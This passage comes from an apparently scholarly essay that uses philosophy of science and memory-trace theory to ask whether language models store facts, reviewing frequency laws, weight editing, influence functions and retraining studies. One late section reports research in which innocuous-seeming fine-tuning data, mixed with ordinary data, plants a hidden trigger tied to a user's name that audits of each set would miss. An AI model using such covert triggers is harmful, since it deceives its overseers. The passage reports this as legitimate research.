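Hempel also argued that Craig's method loses some predictions. In his example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether. It also catches fire in air warmer than 30°C. Each of the first five symptoms also occurs in other substances, and the theory includes no observable test that proves a sample is white phosphorus. The theory therefore implies nothing about observations except logical truths, and Craig's method turns it into an empty system. Yet a chemist who finds all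 five symptoms in a sample can reasonably infer that it is white phosphorus and predict that it will catch fire. A chemist who had already watched many such samples burn could make the same prediction without naming the substance, but the theory supports it before anyone has seen such a sample burn.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey found another way to avoid theoretical terms, which was to replace each one with "there is something that". Applied to memory, his method gives a sentence such as "there is some lasting state that repeated exposure produces and that produces the right answer". Hempel noted that such a sentence drops the name but still asserts that the thing exists.

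Hempel's 1958 paper assumes that a theory is a formal system with rules that tie some of its terms to observations. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later came to think this picture misleading, though "not strictly untenable". Hempel's doubts don't undermine Craig's proof, but they affect how much it can show about actual science.

### Skinner's practical objection

Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, argued that theories hold research back. By a theory, he meant any explanation of behaviour by events at some other level of observation, described in other terms and measured, if at all, in other dimensions. Such events include changes at synapses, mental events such as expectations, and the purely conceptual states in theories like Hull's. He accepted that these events might occur and that other sciences might study them. But he objected that when we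 say an animal acts in a certain way because it expects food, we then have to explain the expectation, which is probably harder than explaining the act, and we tend to forget to do so.

One theory held that an animal stops responding after rewards end because an internal state like fatigue builds up with each response. Skinner had observed a pigeon pecking 7,000 times at a constant rate without reward, so fatigue was unlikely to explain why responses in other experiments died out after a few hundred. He preferred to study how the earlier schedule of rewards affected the rate of pecking, since he could control the schedule and count the pecks.

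Skinner's complaint applies to some uses of "stored" in research on language models. If we say that a model gives the right answer because it has stored the fact, we still have to explain why it stored that fact and not another, and document counts may help more with this than a search through the weights. But someone who measures the inner state separately and checks whether it predicts the answer has not stopped explaining too early, which was Skinner's worry. Psychologists in 1950 had almost no way to do this.

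### What "habit strength" could mean

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, showed that psychologists used words like "habit strength" in two ways. Hull's equation for it was

$$H = M\,(1-e^{-kw})\,e^{-jt}\,e^{-ut'}\,(1-e^{-iN}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rewards, $w$ their size, $t$ the delay before each reward, and $t'$ the time between the stimulus and the response. The other letters are constants. If response strength is proportional to $H$, asking whether habit strength exists is only asking whether these four quantities affect responses as the equation specifies. We could also group the four factors differently and name each group. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways to do this, and the data do not favour any one of them.

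They called a quantity of this sort an intervening variable. Electrical resistance is an example, because stating a wire's resistance just means stating how much current a given voltage will produce in it. A hypothetical construct, such as "electron", commits us to something that exists beyond the observations. If we assume that a gas consists of small moving particles, we can derive the law that its pressure times its volume is constant at a fixed temperature, but we cannot derive the particles' existence from that law. So the law could hold even if the particles did not exist, whereas habit strength in the narrow sense must exist if Hull's equation is correct.

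This creates a problem for Hull's own defence of habit strength. Hempel quotes him as finding it hard to believe that a stimulus from long ago could still be "causally active", and Hull wanted habit strength to be the present cause. But the equation defines habit strength entirely by past rewards and their timing. To be a present cause, it would have to be a state of the animal's body, and then the theory could be false even if the equation fitted every experiment. Hempel gives a less metaphysical reason for wanting such a state. Laws that connect events separated in space or time have usually turned out to have exceptions, and theories about what happens in between have often explained them.

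MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that a word can shift from being shorthand to naming a real part of the system without anyone defending the change. Freud's followers could introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs and later explain symptoms by saying it was dammed up or flowing back into old channels, although the nervous system has no such channels. The meaning of "stored knowledge" can shift in the same way. If it only means that the model has seen a fact often enough to answer correctly, it doesn't refer to anything that could be found in a particular layer.

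### States as classes of histories

Skinner accepted one kind of theory, a "formal representation of the data reduced to a minimal number of terms". Staddon (2020), in *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis*, uses this phrase to defend internal states that nobody can measure directly. In *Theoretical behaviorism* (Staddon, 2021), such a state is conceptual, not physiological, and determines which responses are available to the organism in a given situation.

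We can define a state of this kind using only histories and responses. Let $r(hz)$ be the response after a history $h$ followed by further inputs $z$. Then two histories are equivalent if no possible future would reveal a difference between them:

$$h \sim h' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad r(hz) = r(h'z)\ \text{ for every } z.$$

A state is a class of equivalent histories. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the theory of computation, applies this idea to systems that give yes-or-no outputs. A machine with finitely many states can reproduce such a system's behaviour if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state for each class.

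Imagine a learner that reads documents and can say where the Space Needle is once it has read three that mention the location. After ten documents, each of which either mentions the location or does not, there are 1,024 possible histories. They fall into only four classes:

| Mentions so far | Possible histories | Correct now? | Correct after one more mention? | Correct after two more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
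| 0 | 1 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | 968 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The learner would give the same answers now in each of the first three rows, but these are different states because its answers would differ after further reading. The count makes the law much shorter, since we no longer have to list the histories. It adds no observable prediction, because anyone who knows the history can work out the count. Someone who has lost the reading records would gain a lot from a counter inside the learner, if it has one.

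A learner may not have a dial. One learner might turn a dial at each mention, while another might keep copies of the first three relevant documents and answer once it has all three. Both have the same four classes and respond alike to everything they read. The count is an intervening variable that applies to both, but the dial is a hypothetical construct that is true of only the first.

We can still infer something about the mechanism from the classes. Suppose that a learner's physical state and what it reads next together fix its responses. If two histories left it in the same physical state, it would respond identically whatever it read next, so the histories would belong to the same class. Histories in different classes must therefore leave it in different physical states. This shows that there must be a trace somewhere, but not where it is. It also depends on the initial assumption, which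 proponents of mnemic causation reject.

### Copying and editing a network

For a network, we can check this by copying the finished weights. The copy answers as the original does, so the weights meet Russell's demand for a sufficient present state. Even a copy on a new computer descends from the original training run, as a defender of mnemic causation could point out, but that descent makes no difference to its answers. A computer would process the same billion numbers in exactly the same way if someone had arrived at them by chance.

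By the standard of MacCorquodale and Meehl, a network's whole set of weights is more than shorthand for its training history. We can read the weights without knowing anything about the training data, and a theory of how training shaped them could be false even if it predicted every output. A trace of one particular fact is harder to identify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. But the variables that would explain the network's computation, often called features, are generally not single neurons or single weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to postulate and then discover.

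Hempel's dilemma therefore arises again inside the network. The weights are now among the observables, and features are the unobserved entities that link them to the outputs. Craig's theorem still applies, because it lets us draw the line between observable and theoretical terms almost anywhere. Here, the network's own arithmetic is already a complete account without theoretical terms. It predicts every output correctly, but it involves billions of multiplications and gives us little idea which of them matter for the network's answers about the Space Needle.

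Editing provides a more specific argument for traces. Researchers such as Meng and colleagues change a model's output about a fact by directly altering some of its weights. Suppose an engineer edits a model to output "Lisbon" as the location of the Space Needle, although no training document placed it there. A law based only on the training data will still predict that the model outputs "Seattle", but someone who knows how the changed weights affect the computation can predict "Lisbon".

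The edit can be treated as one more event in the model's history and included in the law along with the training documents, but the law must then include a description of the edit. If the description specifies which weights changed and by how much, the law is no longer limited to things an outsider can observe. If it is just "an edit intended to produce the answer Lisbon", it covers edits that failed as well as ones that worked. A record of successes could support a useful behavioural law, for instance that a certain editing method works nine times out of ten, but that law can't be used to predict whether a new method that changes different weights will work. Adding a separate entry for every possible change to the weights would make the law as unmanageable as Craig's axioms.

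A successful edit shows that the altered weights can affect the answer, but not that they held the original fact, because a change elsewhere in the network might override a fact that is still stored. In *Reconstructing Memory*, De Brigard (2011) adopts a stricter test from the philosopher Carl Craver. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes the part. For example, removing certain receptors from part of a rat's hippocampus stops it from forming maps of its surroundings, and altering the rat's behaviour can alter how the connections there strengthen. If we taught a network a new location for the tower, nearly every part would pass the second half of this test, because each step of ordinary training changes practically all the weights. To single out a trace, we would also have to ask how large each change is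 and how much it matters for this fact compared with others.

### Whether the weights hold content

Even if we found the weights that matter most for the Space Needle, they would also affect the model's answers about other things, so it would be hard to say that they contain this fact. A memory with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows the difficulty. It returns $w_1k_1 + w_2k_2$ for the cue $(k_1, k_2)$. To return 4 for the cue $(1, 1)$ and 2 for the cue $(1, -1)$, it needs $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. Setting either weight to zero makes both answers wrong, so neither weight holds just one of the answers.

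But each fact does have its own direction. To change the first answer from 4 to 6 and leave the second alone, we add 1 to both weights, a move along $(1, 1)$. This works because the two cues are at right angles. Now suppose the memory must also return 3 for the cue $(1, 0)$, as it already does. The same edit would change that answer to 4, and any other edit that changed the first answer would also change at least one of the other two. A large network has far more weights to adjust, but it also has far more facts that an edit could change by accident.

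The direction $(1, 1)$ also belongs to the first fact only because the memory receives that cue for it. With different cues, the same weights would give different answers. Any content the weights have therefore depends on the rest of the network, which must turn the words "Space Needle" into the right cue and the memory's output into a city's name. The weights may still have content, since ink marks on a page have meaning even though they depend on readers who know the language.

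Philosophers of memory disagree about whether traces in the brain have content. De Brigard thinks a trace is a disposition of a network of neurons to return to roughly the activity it had during the original experience. On this view, the brain produces the content anew when a cue triggers the disposition, rather than storing a picture of the event. In support, he cites brain-imaging studies in which remembering sights reactivates visual areas and remembering sounds reactivates auditory areas. People with damage to the visual cortex can also lose the visual details of past events while keeping other information about them, such as names.

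De Brigard considers the objection that this evidence concerns the general processes of remembering and not the traces of particular events. For example, magnetic stimulation of one region of the prefrontal cortex made people more accurate at remembering words they had studied, but the effect was not specific to any one word. He replies by rejecting the distinction between a trace and the processes of encoding and retrieval. This fits his view of traces as dispositions, but it gives up some of what researchers hoped to find by searching for a particular memory. Similarly, if disabling a layer of a language model ruins its answers about thousands of landmarks, we learn something about how the model recalls facts in general but very little about its knowledge of the Space Needle.

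In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski defends the view that memory traces have content. Critics argue that when many memories share the same connections, no single trace can link a recollection to one particular event. Some also think an accurate memory may need no information from the original experience. Andonovski replies that an engram may work like a file with two parts. A stable index in the hippocampus would point to the event, while a pattern spread across the cortex would represent what it was like. The index would still point to the same event if some details changed, which would explain how you can misremember a boat's colour and still be remembering that boat.

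This is harder to apply to facts in a language model, because the index in Andonovski's account ties a memory to one experience. A model may have been trained on thousands of documents about the Space Needle, and its answer does not refer to any of them. The claim that the trace holds information about the tower could still carry over.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a neural network's internal computations amount to an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They reject the view that networks are black boxes that predict without explaining. For them, the intermediate steps of a faithful explanation must match the network's activity layer by layer, so matching its final answers is not enough. They count patterns of activity as representations when the patterns correspond to something in the input. But the weights produce this activity only when the network processes a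 prompt, which leaves room for a view like De Brigard's, in which what remains between prompts is a disposition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that a model may have memorised some answers, and that humans may not be able to understand everything it has learned.

Whether the weights store content or only a disposition affects what we should expect from experiments. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that we can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and that we know these measurements agree by discovery, not by definition. We can test a claim about stored content in a similar way. If some part of the weights holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, then editing that part to change the city to Lisbon should also change the model's answers to reworded questions and to questions about which country the tower is in. If the edit changes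 only how the model completes the one sentence, that part held something closer to a disposition to complete that sentence.

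## Laws that predict what a model knows from its training data

Researchers can predict many of a network's answers without deciding whether its weights hold content or only dispositions. A model tends to recall facts about a subject better when the model is larger and when its training data mentions the subject more often. Researchers have turned this rough pattern into equations, checked it against training data they could search in full, and begun to predict what a model would do if it were trained without particular documents. An internal readout has a positive predictive increment only if it improves on the best of these predictions.

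### Model size and topic frequency

Smith and colleagues asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether the work was relevant to the topic. The study combined the two results into a quality score between 0 and 1.

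The main analysis covered 16 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), with between 1 and 405 billion weights. This made 384 combinations of a model and a topic, and their scores followed the law

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma).$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights, also known as the parameter count, and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ has an S-shaped graph, a sigmoid, and turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The best fit had $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$, values that make sense only if $P$ counts billions of weights. With these constants, the law gives the following scores:

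| Model size | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The curve is steepest where quality is 0.5. Its slope there is $\alpha/4$, or 0.37, per tenfold increase in weights, and $\beta/4$, or 0.115, per tenfold increase in works. Straight lines fitted to the data are shallower because they also cover the flatter ends of the curve. Their slopes are about 0.22 per tenfold increase in weights within the Llama family, and about 0.08 per tenfold increase in works across all four families. According to the sigmoid, increasing a model's weights tenfold raises quality as much as increasing the number of works on a topic about 1,600-fold.

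Size alone accounts for 42% of the variance in the 384 scores, and the number of works adds another 18 points, for the 60% mentioned earlier. Smith and colleagues report that the share rises to between 74% and 94% within single families, but that comparison makes the law look better than it is. Each within-family figure comes from a straight line fitted to one average score per model, with only three to six models in each family, and averaging over topics removes much of the scatter that makes a single topic hard to predict. The corresponding figure for all 16 models together is 79%.

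A model's size can't predict which facts that model has learned, because it is the same for every fact, so the prediction depends on $S$ alone. Across the 38 models, the median rank correlation between the number of works on a topic and the quality of recall was 0.55. The correlation was close to zero for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average score, 0.85, so its scores had less room to vary.

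$S$ is also an indirect measure, because Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data and assumed that topics with more scholarly works appear in it more often. A large $S$ can mean that the same works appear repeatedly or that there are more different works to remember, which should affect recall differently. Some of the unexplained 40% probably comes from parts of the training history that $P$ and $S$ leave out. Models of the same size but with different training differed in quality by up to 0.23.

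Counting citations to individual papers brings the measure closer to single facts. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references and checked them by hand. Among the 81 references in the analysis that matched a real paper, citation count correlated at 0.75 with how closely the details matched the real record, accounting for 56% of the variance. Niimi places an inflection point near 90 citations and a ceiling near 1,200, beyond which the model reproduced records almost word for word. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers, so a single count is not enough to tell how much a model knows about a paper. Because GPT-4.1 selected the papers, the sample may favor those it could reproduce most easily.

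Smith and colleagues found a matching pattern across sizes. The works that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations in the 8-billion version and 806 in the 405-billion version. Larger models reach further into the obscure literature, but slowly. To raise the score for rural school dropout to 0.90, Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights, some thirty times as many as the largest they tested. (The rounded constants above give 33 trillion, which shows how sensitive such extrapolations are.)

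### The idea about storage behind the law

The law contains only observable quantities, but its form came from an idea about how networks work internally. A hidden state with $N$ numbers has room for $N$ directions at right angles to each other. A model that represents more than $N$ concepts must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Reading out one concept then picks up some of the others as noise. For random directions, the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the noise falls as the network grows.

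Smith and colleagues assumed that $N$ grows as a power of $P$, and that a concept's signal grows as a power of how often the training data mentions it. The signal-to-noise ratio is then a product of powers of $P$ and $S$, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$, as in the law. The sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of about two bits of knowledge per weight, which would limit a model with 8 billion weights to roughly two gigabytes.

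Nobody measured signal or noise inside the 16 models. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the signal-to-noise ratio is an intervening variable, because $P$ and $S$ determine it completely, and the curve would fit just as well if superposition did not exist. Smith and colleagues say that the data are consistent with a sigmoid but do not rule out other curves. The signal-to-noise idea still helped them find the law. The predictive increment does not reflect that help, because it compares only finished predictors.

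### Counting facts in open training data

Replacing a proxy with real counts requires finding every passage about a fact, and searching for names does this badly. "Buffalo" may mean a city, an animal or a football team, and a passage about the Buffalo Bills may refer to them only as "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled about 400 million mentions of entities such as people and places in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions. They trained 12 models of up to 1 billion weights on this text, so they can look up every step at which a model trained on a passage about both the subject of a question and its answer.

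The number of passages containing both the subject and the answer tracked the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model better than counts of either alone or Wikipedia page views, the usual measure of popularity in earlier studies. The models reached 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together but only 7.4% on the whole test, which is mostly questions about rare facts.

Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 shared passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models recall less-cited papers. Both results can fit the sigmoid, because extra weights barely help at its flat lower end, and models this small may be at that end for all but the most common facts.

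Gottesman and colleagues also saved the models at regular points during training and tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps to see which facts it had learned or forgotten since the previous test. Both learning and forgetting increased with how often a fact appeared in the training data. Forgetting may have increased partly because a model can forget only what it knows, and it knows more of the frequent facts. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared at most ten times. It forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times, so a high count does not guarantee a stable answer.

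Timing also mattered, and its effect varied by the kind of fact. The model learned most about countries between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, and most about religions between 60,000 and 80,000. The wording of the passages may matter too. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, the ones the model got right came more often from passages that named both the subject and the answer rather than using pronouns or nicknames. Nobody has yet tested whether the wording is the cause by rewriting the passages and retraining the model.

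A law could include the number of shared passages, when they appeared in training and how they referred to the subject, and it would still be a behavioural law because none of these requires looking at the weights. But each addition makes the law harder to apply to a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

### Where frequency stops predicting

Frequency also helps predict whether a model will stick to a memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". It did so less often when the training data frequently mentioned the subject together with the true answer. Facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training were easier to override.

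This relationship does not hold for every model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a similar test with 218 countries on 31 models. Seventeen of the models clearly kept to the true capital more often for countries with frequently used names. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as the older Pythia models that show the effect, so they may have seen even obscure capitals often enough for frequency to stop mattering. Or the frequency measure may be at fault, because it came from general word counts rather than Qwen's own training data. The first explanation fits the flat upper end of a sigmoid. If it is right, frequency will become a weaker predictor of which common facts a model knows as training sets grow, though it could still help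 predict which rare ones it knows.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A behavioural law can account for wording because the prompt is observable, but a count of training documents doesn't measure it.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of frequency on a different ability, answering questions about a text that contains the needed information, and found none. They tested models on 100 Wikipedia extracts, each with 12 questions, and on versions of the extracts rewritten with invented names, numbers and dates. OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 80.9% of the original questions correctly and 75.6% of the rewritten ones. If this advantage came from having often read the real names, it should be larger for extracts whose names are common in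 the training data. The researchers counted the names in OLMo's training data and found a correlation of −0.10 between their frequency and the advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03.

This is weak evidence against the laws of recall, because the test measured how much familiarity helps a model read a text, not whether the model remembers facts. The extracts also all concerned famous topics, so there were few rare names to compare with the common ones, and averaging the counts over each extract may hide the names that matter. Tighidet and colleagues accept that exposure during training could still have an influence. The result does show that an average name count, which is easy to calculate and sounds relevant, can fail to predict an effect of training that certainly exists.

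### How far a new fact spreads

Frequency laws describe what a model has learned from all of its training. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied how a single new text changes a model that is already trained. They used 1,320 short texts, most of them strange or false. One text about hurricanes ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

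They called this spread priming, and measured it by how much more likely the keyword became in prompts that had nothing to do with the text:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}\right].$$

Here $k$ is the keyword, and $c$ runs over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" after such a prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100.

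Sun and colleagues inserted each text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, starting again from the original model for each text. They compared eight measurements available before training, including the text's length, how easy it was to read, and how well the model predicted it as a whole. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in that text before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in three families of models, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama.

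Each of the 12 keywords appeared in 110 different texts, and the correlation also held among texts that shared a keyword. The keyword's starting probability in the unrelated prompts was the same for all of these texts, so only the context in the new text could account for the difference. The correlation among them therefore can't be explained by an unlikely word having more room to become likely.

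The keyword's probability is an output of the model, so anyone who can obtain next-token probabilities can use this law without examining the network's internals. In the notation for the predictive increment, this probability belongs to the record of behaviour, $B$. It also reflects the training history, because earlier texts made "vermilion" an unlikely word in that place. To show that looking inside helps, forecasts of training effects that use internal readouts have to be more accurate than forecasts based on this simple measurement.

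Sun and colleagues also inserted two texts with different themes at once. Each caused about as much priming as it had alone, which suggests that the effects of separate texts can be added together. Many methods for predicting the effects of training data depend on this assumption.

### Predicting the effect of removing training examples

Data attribution is more ambitious than counting, because it has to predict the effects of changes to the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom give each of $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example takes part in training and 0 if it does not. Let $f(\mathbf{w})$ be the trained model's loss on a test question, a number that is lower when the model finds the right answer more probable. Training once with every example gives $f(\mathbf{1})$, and the prediction for any other choice of examples is

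$$\hat f(\mathbf{w}) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1).$$

The derivatives, which form the influence function, measure how the loss would change if an example counted slightly more. If the loss is 2.00 and two documents have influences of −0.03 and −0.05, the predicted loss with both removed is 2.08.

The difficulty lies in calculating the derivatives. The classical formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it for a training example $z$ and a question $z'$, is

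$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The two gradients describe how the losses on the question and on the training example change with the weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion rows and columns, which makes it far too large to invert. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true for a large network.

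MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, avoids this formula by working backwards through the training run. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the final weights. For each training step, from last to first, it loads that step's weights and batch, calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to the loss through that update, and converts the derivative into one with respect to the weights before the step. The sum of an example's contributions is its exact influence, provided that the seed and data order stay fixed and that small changes in the data cause only smooth changes in the result.

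To test such predictions, researchers remove random sets of examples, retrain the model each time, and compare the actual losses with the predicted ones. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over test questions. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly. With 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97 when the examples came from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), while earlier methods did no better than chance. These results are much stronger than any from document counts, but they concern the loss after fine-tuning, not which facts a model knows after training from scratch.

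The scores fall as more data is removed, and are noticeably lower at 20% than at 1%. Redundancy is one reason to expect this. If two pages both give the Space Needle's location, and either is enough for the model to learn it, removing one page changes nothing. Each page's influence is then close to zero, so adding the two influences wrongly predicts that removing both pages would also change little.

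MAGIC also requires a lot of compute. Each test question takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, so 100 questions would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. Retraining without a chosen set of documents takes one run and gives results for all 100 questions, but only for that set. MAGIC is therefore worth using when someone has a few questions and wants to compare many possible changes to the data.

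### Whether attribution counts as a behavioural law

MAGIC's final formula is a behavioural law in that it relates only the choice of training examples to the resulting loss. But the calculation uses the network's weights at every step of training, so nobody could do it without access to those weights.

What a law states doesn't depend on how researchers discovered it. In principle, one could estimate the same influences without inspecting any weights, by retraining the model many times with small changes to the data and recording the outputs. Using the weights is a shortcut to finding a relationship that holds between data and output anyway. On this view, MAGIC's formula is a behavioural law that researchers happened to derive from internal information, much as Smith and colleagues based the form of their law on ideas about superposition.

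MAGIC doesn't support localisation either, because it adds up effects across all the weights and never identifies a layer or group of neurons where a fact is stored. It needs access to weights, so its accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary outsider could predict, and anyone with that access could simply run the finished model. MAGIC is useful for predicting the outputs of models that nobody has trained, such as the one that would have resulted if a certain website had been left out of the training data.

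A law of this kind also has to specify what "influence" means. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that this depends on which behaviour we measure, how we change the example, and what further training we assume. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could calculate the alternatives accurately. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw score for an answer. The ranking after one extra training step was almost unrelated to the ranking after re-optimising the whole model. So two attribution methods can disagree about which document most affects what a model knows about the Space Needle without either being wrong.

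### Effects of training that do not add up

The most direct way to test whether a model knows a fact because of certain documents is to remove them and train again. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with small models, including one trained on Wikipedia. They took 3,221 facts whose subject and answer appeared together at least ten times, and counted a fact as learned if the model preferred the right answer under three different phrasings. For each learned fact, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer, as well as sentences that mentioned only one of them if that one was fairly rare. A new model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3%, only 3.2 percentage points below the original 20.5%.

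The small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The new model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts the original had learned, but got about 160 right that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker competition between answers. A model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, may be less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably contributed too, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders and each result comes from a single run.

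Even so, the model still knew roughly 400 of the 660 facts after the removal of the training sentences that a frequency law would use to predict them. The filter may have missed some paraphrases, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from related facts or from how common the answer is. However, retraining experiments from 2026 reviewed by Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing mentions of entities makes models less likely to learn facts about them. Frequency therefore has a causal effect on what models learn, but the sentences that state a fact are only part of its training history.

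Influence functions did not recover the rest in any simple way. Sindlinger and colleagues used approximations of the classical formula, because MAGIC would have needed too much computation for so many questions. They looked at facts the model lost after the removal, so the missing sentences clearly mattered. For each answer, they examined the ten sentences that had the most influence according to one leading approximation. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 66% mentioned just one.

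Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some training examples had no visible effect until the researchers added other, harmless examples. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

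Longer training does not explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues trained the model on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps, it still gave no German answers. With twenty times as many of Michael's lists, at most 4% of its answers were German. When the training set was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was highest, at 59%, when 30% of the lists were Michael's, and it was zero when all or none of them were.

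The effect also occurs when the unusual trait is visible in the data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 answers that gave outdated names for birds, again for a user called Michael. These answers alone had little effect on the model's other answers. When they added 20,000 answers with modern bird names for other users, the model responded to Michael like someone from the nineteenth century 72% of the time.

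A law that adds up a fixed effect for each document cannot describe these results. Neither the German-trained lists nor the ordinary ones produce any German on their own, so the law would predict none from the two together. An audit that tested each set separately would find both harmless.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is $3a + b$ when a prompt contains both the number task and Michael's name, $3a$ when it contains only the task, and $b$ when it contains only the name. The 3 assumes that the task affects the model more strongly than a name does. Fitting Michael's lists requires $3a + b = 1$. Many values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy this, but training tends to favour small ones, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. The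 model therefore connects German mostly with the task, and in an ordinary conversation Michael's name raises the tendency only to 0.1. Fitting the other users' lists as well requires $3a = 0$, so $a$ must be 0 and $b$ must be 1, and Michael's name alone raises the tendency to 1.

This explanation refers only to features of the data and the model's outputs, so it is a behavioural law, though in it the effect of an example depends on the rest of the training set. It also requires a fuller history than the text of the documents, because Michael's lists look like any others, and predicting the German answers requires knowing what instruction the model had when it wrote them. The regression explains why a mixture should work better than either set alone, but not how well it will work for a given model. The best proportion varied between repeated experiments, and with 100,000 of Michael's lists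 a Gemma model learned to answer in German without any ordinary lists, reaching 74% in one run.

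## Methods that locate stored knowledge in the weights

Using a law fitted to training data doesn't require knowing what training did inside the network. Researchers who look for stored facts start with the finished weights, usually those in the MLP layers. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and their arithmetic resembles a memory lookup.

### Keys and values

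Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write an MLP layer's computation as a sum, with $f$ standing for the nonlinear function between its two matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of the second is its value. Together they make up one neuron. When the hidden state $x$ points in a similar direction to a key, $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is large, and the layer adds a large multiple of that key's value to the hidden state.

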